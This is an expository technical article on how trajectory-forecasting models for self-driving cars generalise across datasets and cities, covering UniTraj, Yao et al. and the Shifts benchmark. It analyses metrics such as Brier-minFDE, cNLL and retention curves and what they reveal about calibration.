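Forecasting datasets differ in the task they set as well as in their streets. The table shows three that researchers often use, as Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, describe them. (This is Lan Feng's team, not the Feng and colleagues who recalibrated lidar detectors on KITTI.)

| Dataset | History given | Time to forecast | Spacing of map points | Extent of map |
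|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 0.2 to 2 m | about 200 m |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | about 0.5 m | about 200 m |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | about 1 m | about 500 m |

In INTERACTION, another dataset, with recordings from 18 locations around the world, forecasters predict 3 seconds of future from 1 second of history, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* (2024). A different history length can reduce accuracy by itself. Xu (2024), in *Adapting to Length Shift*, reports that forecasters become significantly less accurate when the history they get in use is longer or shorter than in training.

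The datasets also differ in which road users are scored. Argoverse 2 uses one road user per recording and Waymo up to eight, sometimes including the recording vehicle. The creators of both searched their recordings for difficult situations (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025, *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*), so neither dataset is a random sample of driving. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) concludes that such differences make it largely infeasible to test across datasets without first converting the data to a common format.

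### Why the usual scores say little about confidence

The standard accuracy scores use only the forecast path that came closest to the truth. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance in metres between the car's true final position and the nearest forecast end point. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) averages the distance over the whole path. Neither score uses the probabilities that the forecaster gives its paths, so a forecaster that gives the right path a probability of 0.01 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99.

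Argoverse 2 therefore uses a score that adds a penalty for a low probability:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE}=\text{minFDE}+(1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the path that came closest. If that path missed by 2 m, the score is 2.01 at $p=0.9$ and 2.64 at $p=0.2$. The penalty can never exceed 1, so a longer miss swamps it. A path that misses by 3.5 m at $p=0.9$ scores 3.51, far worse than the 2 m miss to which the forecaster gave only a 20% chance.

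A large calibration error can therefore look like a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a forecaster always gives its top-ranked path a probability of 0.8 and each of the other five 0.04. In the city where it was trained, the top-ranked path is the closest to the true one in 80% of cases, as its confidence implies. In a new city this falls to 55%, but the closest of the six paths still ends 1 m from the truth on average, so minFDE is 1 m in both cities. The 25-point calibration gap raises Brier-minFDE from 1.22 to 1.44, the same increase as an extra 22 cm of error in the endpoint would cause.

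Brier-minFDE can even reward overconfidence. Suppose that at some junction "straight on" turns out closest in 50% of cases, "right" in 30% and "left" in 20%. A forecaster that states exactly these probabilities gets an average penalty of

$$0.5\,(1-0.5)^2+0.3\,(1-0.3)^2+0.2\,(1-0.2)^2=0.400.$$

A forecaster that assigns probabilities of 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03 gets a better score, 0.387, even though the 0.03 is for a left turn that happens one time in five. The original Brier score avoids this problem by also penalising the probability given to every path that did not happen. NLL avoids it too.

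Measuring calibration properly would mean grouping forecasts by the probability of their most probable path, then counting how often that path was the closest to the one actually taken, or how often it ended within 2 m of the true endpoint. This is easiest for forecasters that choose from a fixed list of candidate paths, because the choice is ordinary classification and expected calibration error (ECE) applies unchanged.

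### Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes

Lan Feng and colleagues converted the three datasets in the table to one format, with 2 seconds of history, 6 seconds to forecast, and a map reaching 100 m from the car. They trained three forecasters on each dataset in turn and tested them on all three datasets, scoring only the forecasts for vehicles. The forecasters were AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). The table gives MTR's Brier-minFDE, where lower is better.

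| Trained on | Training paths | Tested on nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

MTR and the other two forecasters did worse on every dataset they had not been trained on. For all three, training on Waymo transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes.

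The probability penalty lies between 0 and 1, so any rise in the score of more than 1 must come partly from longer misses. The MTR trained on nuScenes scored 7.38 on Waymo, 5.25 more than the MTR trained on Waymo, so its closest path must have ended at least 4.25 m farther from the truth on average. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. On nuScenes, the Waymo-trained MTR scored only 0.24 worse than the nuScenes-trained one, and a drop in the probability of the closest path from 0.6 to 0.37 could cause that without any change in the paths. None of the scores in UniTraj measures calibration error, so the large increases on unfamiliar datasets don't show whether the forecasters became less confident.

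Size alone does not explain Waymo's advantage as a training set. When Lan Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot separately on 30,000 randomly chosen paths from each dataset, the datasets ranked in the same order. The prediction error (Brier-minFDE), averaged over the two datasets each model had not seen, was 4.2 after training on Waymo, 4.9 after Argoverse 2 and 5.7 after nuScenes.

Lan Feng and colleagues attribute the rest to variety. Waymo has about twice as many left and right turns as nuScenes and Argoverse 2, where cars mostly drive straight. Its paths are also harder to extrapolate, which they measured by extending each car's past motion with a linear Kalman filter, a simple tracking method, and recording how far the predicted endpoint was from the true one. If a car doing 10 m/s brakes and stops after 20 m, a method that assumes constant speed puts it 60 m ahead after six seconds, an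 error of 40 m. The error was below 10 m for about 24% of paths in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. A forecaster trained mostly on cars that hold their speed and direction gets little practice at predicting turns and stops.

Training on all three datasets together improved MTR's score on nuScenes from 2.86 to 2.27, enough for first place on the public nuScenes leaderboard at the time. The gain came largely from rare manoeuvres, with right U-turns improving from 8.13 to 2.98 and left turns from 4.85 to 2.82. Lan Feng and colleagues write that the combined training did better on every type of path, but their own figures show it did worse on stationary cars, at 2.23 compared with 2.15. The hardest paths, those on which the Kalman filter was at least 50 m off, barely improved, from 4.25 to 4.20. AutoBot, a small model, improved on nuScenes but not on Argoverse 2, where its score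 went from 2.51 to 2.54, perhaps because it is too small to make use of so much data.

These gains are on datasets in the training mixture, so they do not show how the combined model would do on a fourth dataset.

### Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore

After conversion, datasets still keep traces of the sensors and annotation software that produced their tracks. Lan Feng and colleagues repeated the test with cities from a single dataset, nuPlan, to exclude most of these traces. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 paths from each city. The table again gives Brier-minFDE.

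| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every forecaster did best in its own city, and the one from Singapore did worst on average. Lan Feng and colleagues expected the Singapore result because traffic there keeps to the left, but driving side can't fully explain how well forecasters transfer. The Boston forecaster did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4), although Boston and Pittsburgh both drive on the right. It also did worse in Pittsburgh than the Pittsburgh forecaster by 1.7, while the Pittsburgh forecaster did worse in Boston than the Boston forecaster by only 0.5. Pittsburgh may contain situations that Boston lacks, and with only 10,000 paths per city, chance could also play a part.

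A change of city alone caused a sizeable loss of accuracy. By the same reasoning as before, the Singapore forecaster's closest path in Pittsburgh ended at least 1.5 m, or most of a car's width, farther from the true position than the local forecaster's.

### Where one city ends and another begins

Splitting one dataset into familiar and unfamiliar traffic is harder than defining a change of city. Yan (2023), in *INT2*, asks how to tell whether two traffic scenes come from the same domain when the map is part of the input and differs from scene to scene. The INT2 dataset records the same intersections over time, so rush hour can serve as one domain and the rest of the day as another, while the map stays the same.

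*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization* (2023) sorts the Argoverse scenes into ten domains, trains forecasters on seven and tests them on the other three. Several leading forecasters did worse on the three unfamiliar domains, even though all the recordings share the same sensors and labels. The paper proposes using Frenet coordinates, which measure how far a car is along a reference line, such as the centre of its lane, and how far to the side of it. In these coordinates, a car following a bend looks much like one following a straight road.

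Some shifts reduce accuracy much less. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) trained a forecaster on INTERACTION and tested it on Argoverse. The minADE rose by 0.14 m, the minFDE by 0.28 m, and the miss rate, usually the share of cases in which even the closest predicted path ends more than 2 m from the true endpoint, by 5%. The increases were smaller when the model was trained on Argoverse and tested on INTERACTION, which the paper attributes to Argoverse's greater variety and wider urban area. A model trained only on roundabouts also largely kept its accuracy elsewhere. None of these scores depend on the probabilities the model assigns to its predicted paths.

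### Does more Waymo data make a forecaster sturdier?

Yao and colleagues expected this, but their results appeared to contradict them. They compared three designs by training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse 2, and then the reverse. QCNet, with about 7.6 million parameters, and Forecast-MAE, with about 1.9 million, represent a path as a sequence of positions. Their own design, EP, has 345,000 parameters and represents paths as polynomials.

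A path of 4.1 seconds, at ten positions per second and two coordinates each, takes 82 numbers. A fifth-degree polynomial for each coordinate, for example, takes 12 in total. These polynomials can describe a smooth turn but not a car that jitters sideways from one moment to the next, so the network can't learn the measurement noise of a particular dataset. They also can't match every real movement exactly.

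EP-F and EP-Q also differ in how they learn from road users that the dataset doesn't score. EP-F uses Forecast-MAE's scheme, which predicts a single path for each of these road users, seen from the scored road user's position, and gives their errors less weight. EP-Q uses QCNet's scheme, which predicts several paths for every road user, scored or not, and weights all their errors equally.

To make the datasets comparable, Yao and colleagues gave every forecaster 5 seconds of history and had it forecast the next 4.1 seconds. They kept only lanes and crosswalks from the maps and scored one fully observed road user per scene. The table shows the minFDE over six paths, in metres. The middle column is the error on Waymo plus the reported rise in error.

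| Forecaster | Waymo to Waymo | Waymo to Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 to Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.92 |

When the forecasters were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, EP-Q's performance dropped the least and ended up level with QCNet's, though EP-Q has less than a twentieth of QCNet's parameters. EP-Q ranked last when the forecasters were both trained and tested on Argoverse 2. The comparison is slightly unfair to QCNet, because memory limits forced Yao and colleagues to train it on Waymo with only the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements in each scene.

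Training on Waymo, the larger dataset, seemed to make forecasters more fragile. When EP-Q returned a single path, its minADE fell by 2% going from training on Argoverse 2 to testing on Waymo, but rose by 78% in the opposite direction. This seems to contradict UniTraj's finding that training on Waymo transfers best.

Most of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Yao and colleagues compare a forecaster's error on an unfamiliar dataset with its error on the dataset it was trained on, so the result also depends on which dataset is easier. With 5 seconds of history, their forecasters nearly always had smaller errors on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. Comparing each forecaster with one of the same design trained on the test dataset removes that effect. The table makes this comparison for EP-Q, with errors in metres for a single predicted path.

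| Tested on | Trained there | Trained on the other dataset | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.82 | 1.14 | 39% |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 | 1.46 | 26% |

Seen this way, moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 increases error less than moving in the other direction, as it did in UniTraj. There, the MTR trained on Waymo had a Brier-minFDE on Argoverse 2 75% above that of the forecaster trained on Argoverse 2, while the MTR trained on Argoverse 2 was 120% above the Waymo-trained forecaster on Waymo. The surprising result in the 2025 study was therefore largely due to how easy Waymo was in its set-up.

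Yao and colleagues suspect this too. Waymo's creators chose recordings in which something difficult happens after the first 1.1 seconds. Extending the history to 5 seconds moves some of these difficult moments into the past, so the forecaster receives them as input and doesn't have to predict them. Yao and colleagues' other explanation is that Waymo's tracks are cleaner than Argoverse 2's, so a forecaster trained on them is less prepared for noisy input. They did not separate the two effects, and they consider the question open.

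This study provides even less evidence about confidence than UniTraj does. MinADE and minFDE over six paths ignore the probabilities assigned to those paths. The single-path versions depend on which path the forecaster gives the highest probability, but not on how high that probability is.

### Using uncertainty to make better forecasts

In *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, Gilles and colleagues (2022) compared the performance of two recent forecasting methods across Argoverse, nuScenes, INTERACTION and Shifts. They wanted to find out which dataset represents real driving best and so produces the forecasters that transfer best. They also proposed a new way to estimate uncertainty and fed the estimates directly into the forecast, which they report improved performance across datasets.

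That is evidence that uncertainty can be useful in a new place, but the benefit they describe is better forecasts, which don't require calibrated probabilities. In an invented example, a forecaster has to offer six end points for a car that might travel anywhere between 20 and 40 m. If it underestimates its uncertainty, it places all six near 30 m and can miss by almost 10 m. If it estimates its uncertainty correctly, it places them 4 m apart from 20 to 40 m, so one is always within 2 m. The second forecaster has a much better minFDE even if the probabilities it attaches to the six points are badly wrong.

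Lan Feng and colleagues credit the study with showing a gap between datasets, but say that it gives little insight into the gap's causes and that its code isn't public. Their own work explains more about the gap but, unlike that study, doesn't examine uncertainty.

### Learning what to expect without labels

Driving world models learn from unlabeled recordings to predict how a traffic scene will develop. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) trains such models on either nuPlan (about 63,000 scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas) or Argoverse 2 (about 200,000 scenes), then tests them on 24,988 Argoverse 2 scenes that none of them had seen. It finds that variety of places matters more than quantity of data, which agrees with UniTraj's comparison of equal-sized datasets.

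This support is weaker than it seems for two reasons. The paper describes Argoverse 2 as coming from Miami and Austin, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture* counts six cities, so the difference in variety may be smaller than assumed. The score is also unusual because it measures the model's average "surprise" at the new scenes instead of an error in metres. Models of this type usually predict their own internal summary of a scene, and a crude summary can lead to low surprise. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model's forecasts are accurate or that its confidence is right.

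Moving to a new city is harder for end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a path for the vehicle, than for trajectory forecasters. A forecaster still receives tracks in a familiar format, but an end-to-end model has to handle both the city's traffic and the look of its streets in one network, along with different sensors if the vehicle changes too. When the model returns only one path and no probability, nobody can check its calibration.

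### Will the pedestrian cross?

Some forecasters predict only whether a pedestrian near the kerb is about to step into the road. Their output is a single probability, so ECE applies directly, without matching paths or boxes. But researchers have mostly compared these predictors by accuracy on held-out data from the dataset used in training, and a predictor that does well there can still do poorly on another dataset.

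A predictor's confidence is especially likely to become unreliable in a new city because base rates can differ there. Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 pedestrians a 10% chance of crossing, and 10 of them cross in the city where it was trained. In a city where people often cross between junctions, 30 of 100 pedestrians for whom the predictor has the same input might cross. A vehicle that slows only when the predicted chance is above 20% would slow for none of them in either city, so the number who step out in front of a vehicle that hasn't slowed would rise from 10 to 30.

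## What did the Shifts vehicle motion prediction benchmark show?

Most tests of motion forecasting models in new cities score only the predicted path closest to the true one, so they reveal little about the models' confidence. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that scores a model's errors and its uncertainty together. It covers weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion, and the vehicle data come from Yandex's self-driving cars.

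### 600,000 scenes from one fleet

The vehicle data consist of 600,000 ten-second scenes. A forecaster receives the first five seconds and predicts the next five as 25 positions, one every 0.2 seconds. Its input consists of the tracks of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, and a map with lanes, crossings and traffic light states.

For each vehicle, the forecaster returns up to five paths, with confidences that add up to 1, and a separate uncertainty score for the forecast as a whole. At a familiar junction, it might give a left turn and a right turn 0.5 each and still return a low uncertainty score, because one of the two paths will almost certainly be close to the one the vehicle takes. At an unfamiliar roundabout, it might give one path 0.9 and return a high uncertainty score.

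The standard split keeps training to dry weather in one city.

| Part | Place | Precipitation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | None | 388,406 |
| Development, in-domain | Moscow | None | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo and Innopolis (Russia), Modiin (Israel) | None, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Evaluation, in-domain | Moscow | None | 26,865 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor (Michigan) | None, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

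Researchers tune their forecasting models on the development data and report final scores on the evaluation data. Two-thirds of the shifted evaluation scenes come from Ann Arbor.

The scenes are harder than ordinary driving. Yandex drew them from a much larger collection recorded over eight months, favouring scenes in which its own forecaster had made mistakes. It also took more scenes from places where its cars drove less often. But it removed scenes in which the car's own systems failed or the tracks were physically impossible, such as when two vehicles overlapped. This may also have removed some of the tracking errors that bad weather causes.

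### Accurate or unsure

Researchers had usually tested robustness and uncertainty separately. They called a model robust if it lost little accuracy on shifted data, and its uncertainty good if it separated shifted cases from in-domain ones. Malinin and colleagues see the two as connected. They think a model should be accurate on unfamiliar data and, where it isn't, its uncertainty should be high enough for someone or something else to take over. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the web page for this part of the benchmark, describes a car that drives more cautiously or asks for human input once the uncertainty reaches a threshold.

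By this principle, a forecaster that is accurate in Tel Aviv should be confident there, even though the city is new to it, and it should be unsure when it meets a rare manoeuvre in Moscow. Forecasters are not supposed to learn from the city and weather labels, which are there for analysing results, because the ways a car's surroundings will differ from the training data aren't known in advance.

### The corrected negative log-likelihood

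Testing this principle requires an error score that handles several possible futures. One candidate is weighted ADE, which multiplies each path's average distance error by the path's confidence and adds up the results. Malinin and colleagues show that a model does best on this score by predicting a single compromise path. At a T-junction where cars must turn left or right, that path goes straight ahead.

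They give a simplified example in which a vehicle ends up near +10 half the time and near −10 the other half. A forecaster that predicts both end points gets an average squared error of about 200, while one that puts everything at zero, where the vehicle never ends up, scores better with about 100.

Their replacement is the corrected negative log-likelihood, or cNLL. It places a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m around every predicted position, and computes how probable the true path was under the mixture of all the predicted paths. Malinin and colleagues then subtract a constant so that a perfect forecast scores zero. After cancelling terms, the score for one vehicle is

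$$\text{cNLL}=-\ln\sum_{k}c_k\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{25}e_{k,t}^2\Bigr),$$

where $c_k$ is the confidence of path $k$ and $e_{k,t}$ its distance in metres from the true position at step $t$. In the example with two end points, the forecaster that offers both gets about 1.1, and the one that puts everything in the middle gets about 51.

Because this score squares the errors, it is very sensitive to large misses. A single path that is 1 m off at every step gets a penalty of 12.5, one that is 2 m off gets 50, and one that is 20 m off gets 5,000. The confidences matter much less. Lowering the confidence of a correct path from 1 to 0.2 adds 1.6 to the penalty, and lowering it to 0.01 adds 4.6, as much as a miss of 0.6 m at every step. A forecaster can therefore have a good cNLL with badly calibrated confidences, as long as one of its five paths is close.

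Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, criticise the fixed spread of 1 m in cNLL. The score uses the same spread for a parked car as for one accelerating towards a junction, and the same after 0.2 seconds as after five. If a forecaster predicts a spread of 3 m for a car's position and misses by 3 m, that spread was reasonable. Ordinary NLL would give it a penalty 1.8 lower for that position than if it had predicted a spread of 1 m, whereas the cNLL penalty is 4.5 whatever spread it predicts.

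Wiederer and colleagues trained one version of their forecaster to predict its own spreads and another with the spread fixed at 1 m. On the evaluation data, the first had an NLL of −19.6. The second had a cNLL of 11.95, which corresponds to an ordinary NLL of 57.9. That is about 77 points worse, probably because 1 m is far too wide for parked cars and for the first moments of any path. cNLL does not measure how well a forecaster predicts its own spreads.

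### How a retention curve works

Retention curves combine the errors with the uncertainty scores. To draw one, an evaluator ranks all forecasts by uncertainty, replaces them one by one with the true outcome, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average error after each replacement. This simulates a car that passes the cases it is least sure of to a perfect helper.

Suppose four forecasts have errors of 10, 4, 1 and 1. The table shows the average error remaining when the uncertainty scores rank the worst errors first and when they rank them last.

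| Forecasts the model keeps | Worst errors flagged first | Worst errors flagged last |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Three | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Two | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| One | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 1.06 | 2.94 |

An uncertainty score unrelated to the errors gives, on average, a straight line and an area of 2, half the average error.

The area can also fall without any improvement in the uncertainty scores. Another forecaster that halves all four errors but flags them at random has an area of 1.0, slightly better than the 1.06 of the forecaster with the perfect ranking. Malinin and colleagues intend this, since they give accuracy and uncertainty equal importance, but it means that a small area doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty scores are good. Dividing the area by half the forecaster's average error gives its size relative to random flagging,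 which is 53% for the perfect ranking in the table.

That share is only a rough guide to the ranking, because it also depends on how the errors are distributed. If the four errors were 16, 0, 0 and 0, perfect flagging would leave 25%. A good ranking can remove more of a forecaster's total error when more of it comes from a few very large errors.

The area under a retention curve depends on how large a model's errors are and how well its uncertainty scores rank them. It doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every uncertainty score would leave the order, and so the area, unchanged. None of the benchmark's metrics shows whether paths given a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

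### What ensembles did for the baselines

Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of forecaster that predict positions one at a time. The behavioural-cloning model uses a recurrent network and assumes a normal distribution for each next position. The deep imitative model uses a normalizing flow.

The Shifts researchers trained up to five copies of each model from different random starts and combined them using Robust Imitative Planning. Each copy proposes ten paths, and every copy then scores all the proposed paths by the probability it assigns them. The method averages each path's scores across the copies, keeps the five paths with the highest averages, and converts those averages into confidences. The uncertainty score is the negative of the mean of these five averages, so it is high when the copies assign low probability to even the best paths.

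The table gives the results on the evaluation data. The gap is the shifted cNLL minus the in-domain cNLL, and the last column is the retention area as a share of the area that random flagging would give.

| Forecaster | cNLL, in-domain | cNLL, shifted | Gap | Retention area | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one model | 60.2 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behavioural cloning, five models | 57.8 | 95.0 | 37.3 | 10.6 | 32% |
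| Flow-based, one model | 50.5 | 76.0 | 25.5 | 14.3 | 52% |
| Flow-based, five models | 51.2 | 78.9 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 53% |

All the forecasters did worse in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor than in Moscow. For the single behavioural-cloning model, the closest predicted path was on average 0.83 m off in Moscow and 1.08 m off on the shifted data, a rise of 31%, while its cNLL rose by 64%. A few very large misses must account for much of the cNLL, because a path that is 0.83 m off at every step would have a cNLL of only 8.6.

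Replacing one behavioural-cloning model with an ensemble of five lowered cNLL by about 4% on both the familiar and the shifted data, so the gap between the two also shrank by about 4%. With the flow-based model, the ensemble raised cNLL on both, and the gap grew by 8%. Ensembling therefore did almost nothing to make forecasts in a new city as good as those in the home city.

Yet the retention area of the behavioural-cloning model fell by 18%. This is possible because the gap compares average errors in two groups of scenes, while the area depends on whether the largest errors get the highest uncertainty, wherever they occur. In the example with errors of 10, 4, 1 and 1, suppose the 4 gets the highest uncertainty, followed by the 10 and then the others. The area is 1.44. If an ensemble ranks the 10 above the 4, the area falls to 1.06, although the errors and their average in each city stay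 the same.

The ranking also improved on the shifted data. With five behavioural-cloning models, the area was 32% of the random value on in-domain data and 35% on shifted data, compared with 37% and 42% for one model. A car that passed on its most uncertain forecasts would have removed errors nearly as efficiently in the new cities as in Moscow, although it would have had more errors left.

For the flow-based model, the ensemble made both cNLL and the ranking slightly worse. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this model's paths vary more. That would help at junctions, where one of several different paths is likely to be right, but make paths needlessly complicated on a straight road. This would fit the scores, since the flow-based model has the lower cNLL but the higher weighted ADE (1.62 against 1.16, both for single models).

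The behavioural-cloning model had the higher cNLL and the smaller retention area, so Malinin and colleagues conclude that its uncertainty was more informative.

Other variants in their appendix weaken the case for large ensembles. An ensemble of three behavioural-cloning models had a lower cNLL than one of five, at 55.9 in-domain and 90.5 on shifted data. A single network with dropout left on while generating paths scored 56.6 and 86.3. The gap between those two scores, 29.7, was 23% smaller than the plain single network's, and its retention area of 10.2 was slightly below that of the five-model ensemble. Malinin and colleagues report the variation between repeated runs for the weather task but not for the vehicle task, so small differences between variants may be due to chance.

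The benchmark also has a score that is less sensitive to very large errors. A forecast counts as acceptable if its cNLL is at most 25, which corresponds to being 1 m off in each of the two directions at every step. The evaluator treats a low uncertainty score as a prediction that the forecast is acceptable and computes F1, which combines the share of kept forecasts that are acceptable with the share of acceptable forecasts that are kept. When the car kept 95% of its forecasts, using an ensemble of five models instead of one raised F1 from 88.4 to 89.7 for behavioural cloning and from 86.3 to 88.9 for the flow-based model.

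*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) trains the same two baselines with an added loss term that pushes uncertainty to follow error, so that the ranking doesn't depend only on what the copies disagree about.

### Why the uncertainty scores missed the new cities

Malinin and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty scores could separate the shifted scenes from the Moscow ones. The AUROC, where 50% is chance, was 52.8% for a single behavioural-cloning model and 52.1% for an ensemble of five, compared with 51.8% and 50.9% for the flow-based model. The best variant, an ensemble with dropout, reached 54.5%. On the development data some ensembles fell below 50%, so their uncertainty tended to be slightly higher in Moscow than in the unfamiliar places.

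Their explanation is that all the scenes may have a lot of data uncertainty, which comes from the situation itself, such as a car waiting at a T-junction without an indicator on. Local training doesn't remove it. If a junction in Moscow is as unpredictable as a junction in Ann Arbor, a forecaster that reports its total uncertainty gives both the same score. Yandex probably made this worse when it filled the Moscow data with cases that its own forecaster had found difficult.

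Easy cases have the same effect. Yandex's tags mark about 434,000 vehicles in the evaluation scenes as stationary and 414,000 as moving forward. A parked car is easy to forecast in any country, so its uncertainty should be low everywhere and do little better than chance at showing which of two cities the car is in.

Uncertainty scores can therefore be useful even when the AUROC is near 50%. Suppose that 2% of forecasts in Moscow and 4% in a new city are disasters, and that all of them get the highest uncertainty scores, while the other forecasts have the same distribution of scores in both places. The AUROC for telling the two cities apart is then only 51%. A planner that reacts to individual forecasts would do well with these scores, but they would give an operator almost no warning that the whole city is unfamiliar.

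The weather part of the benchmark gave better results with a different measure of uncertainty. In the temperature task, the total uncertainty of ten models separated shifted from in-domain data with an AUROC of 66%. Using the disagreement between the models instead raised the AUROC to 80%. The vehicle baselines mostly averaged the scores of the copies, which mixes data uncertainty with disagreement. Some variants also subtracted the standard deviation between the copies from the average, but the best of these reached the 54.5%.

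### The 2021 challenge

The benchmark became a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. Across all three tasks, 50 participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase and 17 teams and individuals in the evaluation phase, according to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*. The organisers ranked the vehicle entries by retention area, with cNLL as the error.

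| Entry | Retention area | cNLL | Weighted ADE | ADE of closest path | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBteam, first | 2.57 | 15.7 | 1.85 | 0.53 | 33% |
| Alexey & Dmitry, second | 2.62 | 15.6 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 34% |
| NTU CMLab Mira, third | 8.64 | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 28% |
| HOME, honourable mention | 3.45 | 24.6 | not reported | 0.54 | 28% |
| Baseline, five behavioural-cloning models | 10.57 | 65.1 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 32% |

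*Transformer based trajectory prediction* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) describes the winning entry, which turns the scene into an image with many channels and passes it to a transformer. The network predicts five paths with a confidence for each, and another output predicts the error of that forecast. This output is trained to match the forecast's negative log-likelihood on each example, and the predicted error is used as the uncertainty score.

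Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, came second with a network that treats lanes and tracks as a graph. They estimated uncertainty with a separate Gaussian process, whose variance grows as a scene's internal features get farther from those of the training scenes. To help keep these distances meaningful, they used spectral normalization, which limits how much a network layer can stretch differences between inputs. They trained on only half of the data.

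The third-place entry, *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021), stayed closest to the baseline. The team gave the behavioural-cloning model a new image encoder and an attention layer, and added distance errors to its training loss. They then combined several copies of the model, using the least confident score instead of the average.

HOME forecasts a heatmap of where the car may end up and derives the uncertainty from that map. Thomas Gilles led the HOME team and the 2022 comparison across datasets. HOME's retention area was smaller than the third-placed team's, but Yandex Research lists it as an honourable mention without giving a reason.

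The two leading entries cut the retention area to a quarter of the baseline's and cNLL to about a quarter. The last column suggests that the retention area shrank almost entirely because their errors were smaller, since their uncertainty scores removed about as much error, compared with random flagging, as the baseline ensemble's did. Postnikov and colleagues credit their narrow lead over second place to more reliable uncertainty, and the figures are consistent with this, but the two retention areas differ by only 2%.

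Both teams probably had smaller errors because they trained directly on the score. Their loss was the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of five paths with a fixed spread of 1 m, which is cNLL apart from the constant. The baselines instead sample their paths from a model that assumes a single normal distribution at each step, so their five paths may all be versions of the same manoeuvre.

Training this way made weighted ADE worse. The winner's was 1.85 m, 71% higher than the baseline's, even though its closest path was much better, so it must have given substantial confidence to paths far from the truth. cNLL hardly reflects this, because a forecaster that spreads its confidence evenly over five paths loses at most 1.6 points as long as one path is right. The third-placed entry had the lowest weighted ADE in the table, so in simple traffic it might be a better choice for a planner that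 has to leave room for every path in proportion to its confidence.

Neither of the two leading teams published separate scores for Moscow and for the shifted data, so the challenge results don't show how much they narrowed the gap between the two. The later fixed-spread forecaster of Wiederer and colleagues had a cNLL of 11.3 in Moscow and 14.7 on the shifted data. That is a rise of 31%, compared with 64% for the baseline ensemble, which suggests that its better forecasts in Moscow also meant better forecasts on the shifted data. The uncertainty scores of the two leading entries still had AUROCs of only 53.1% and 54.0%, and the best AUROC from Wiederer and colleagues was 59.3%.

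### Place and precipitation change together

Every scene in the training data is from Moscow without precipitation, and every shifted scene is from outside Moscow, sometimes with rain, sleet or snow. The baselines' scores therefore combine the effects of a new place and new weather.

According to the published counts, 5,726 of the 50,000 scenes in the full evaluation set have precipitation, and 3,669 of those are from Moscow. The five other places together have the remaining 2,057, so at most 21% of the shifted evaluation scenes can have precipitation. If rain and snow had caused the whole gap for the single behavioural-cloning model, its cNLL in those scenes would have to be around 247, four times the Moscow value. That is possible because the score squares distances, but the new places probably account for most of the gap.

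Even an effect due only to place would combine several differences. Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor differ from Moscow in road layout and in how people drive, and Yandex's cars had driven less in those two cities. Pooling them also hides any difference in how well a forecaster does in each, and because two-thirds of the scenes come from Ann Arbor, the average mostly reflects that city.

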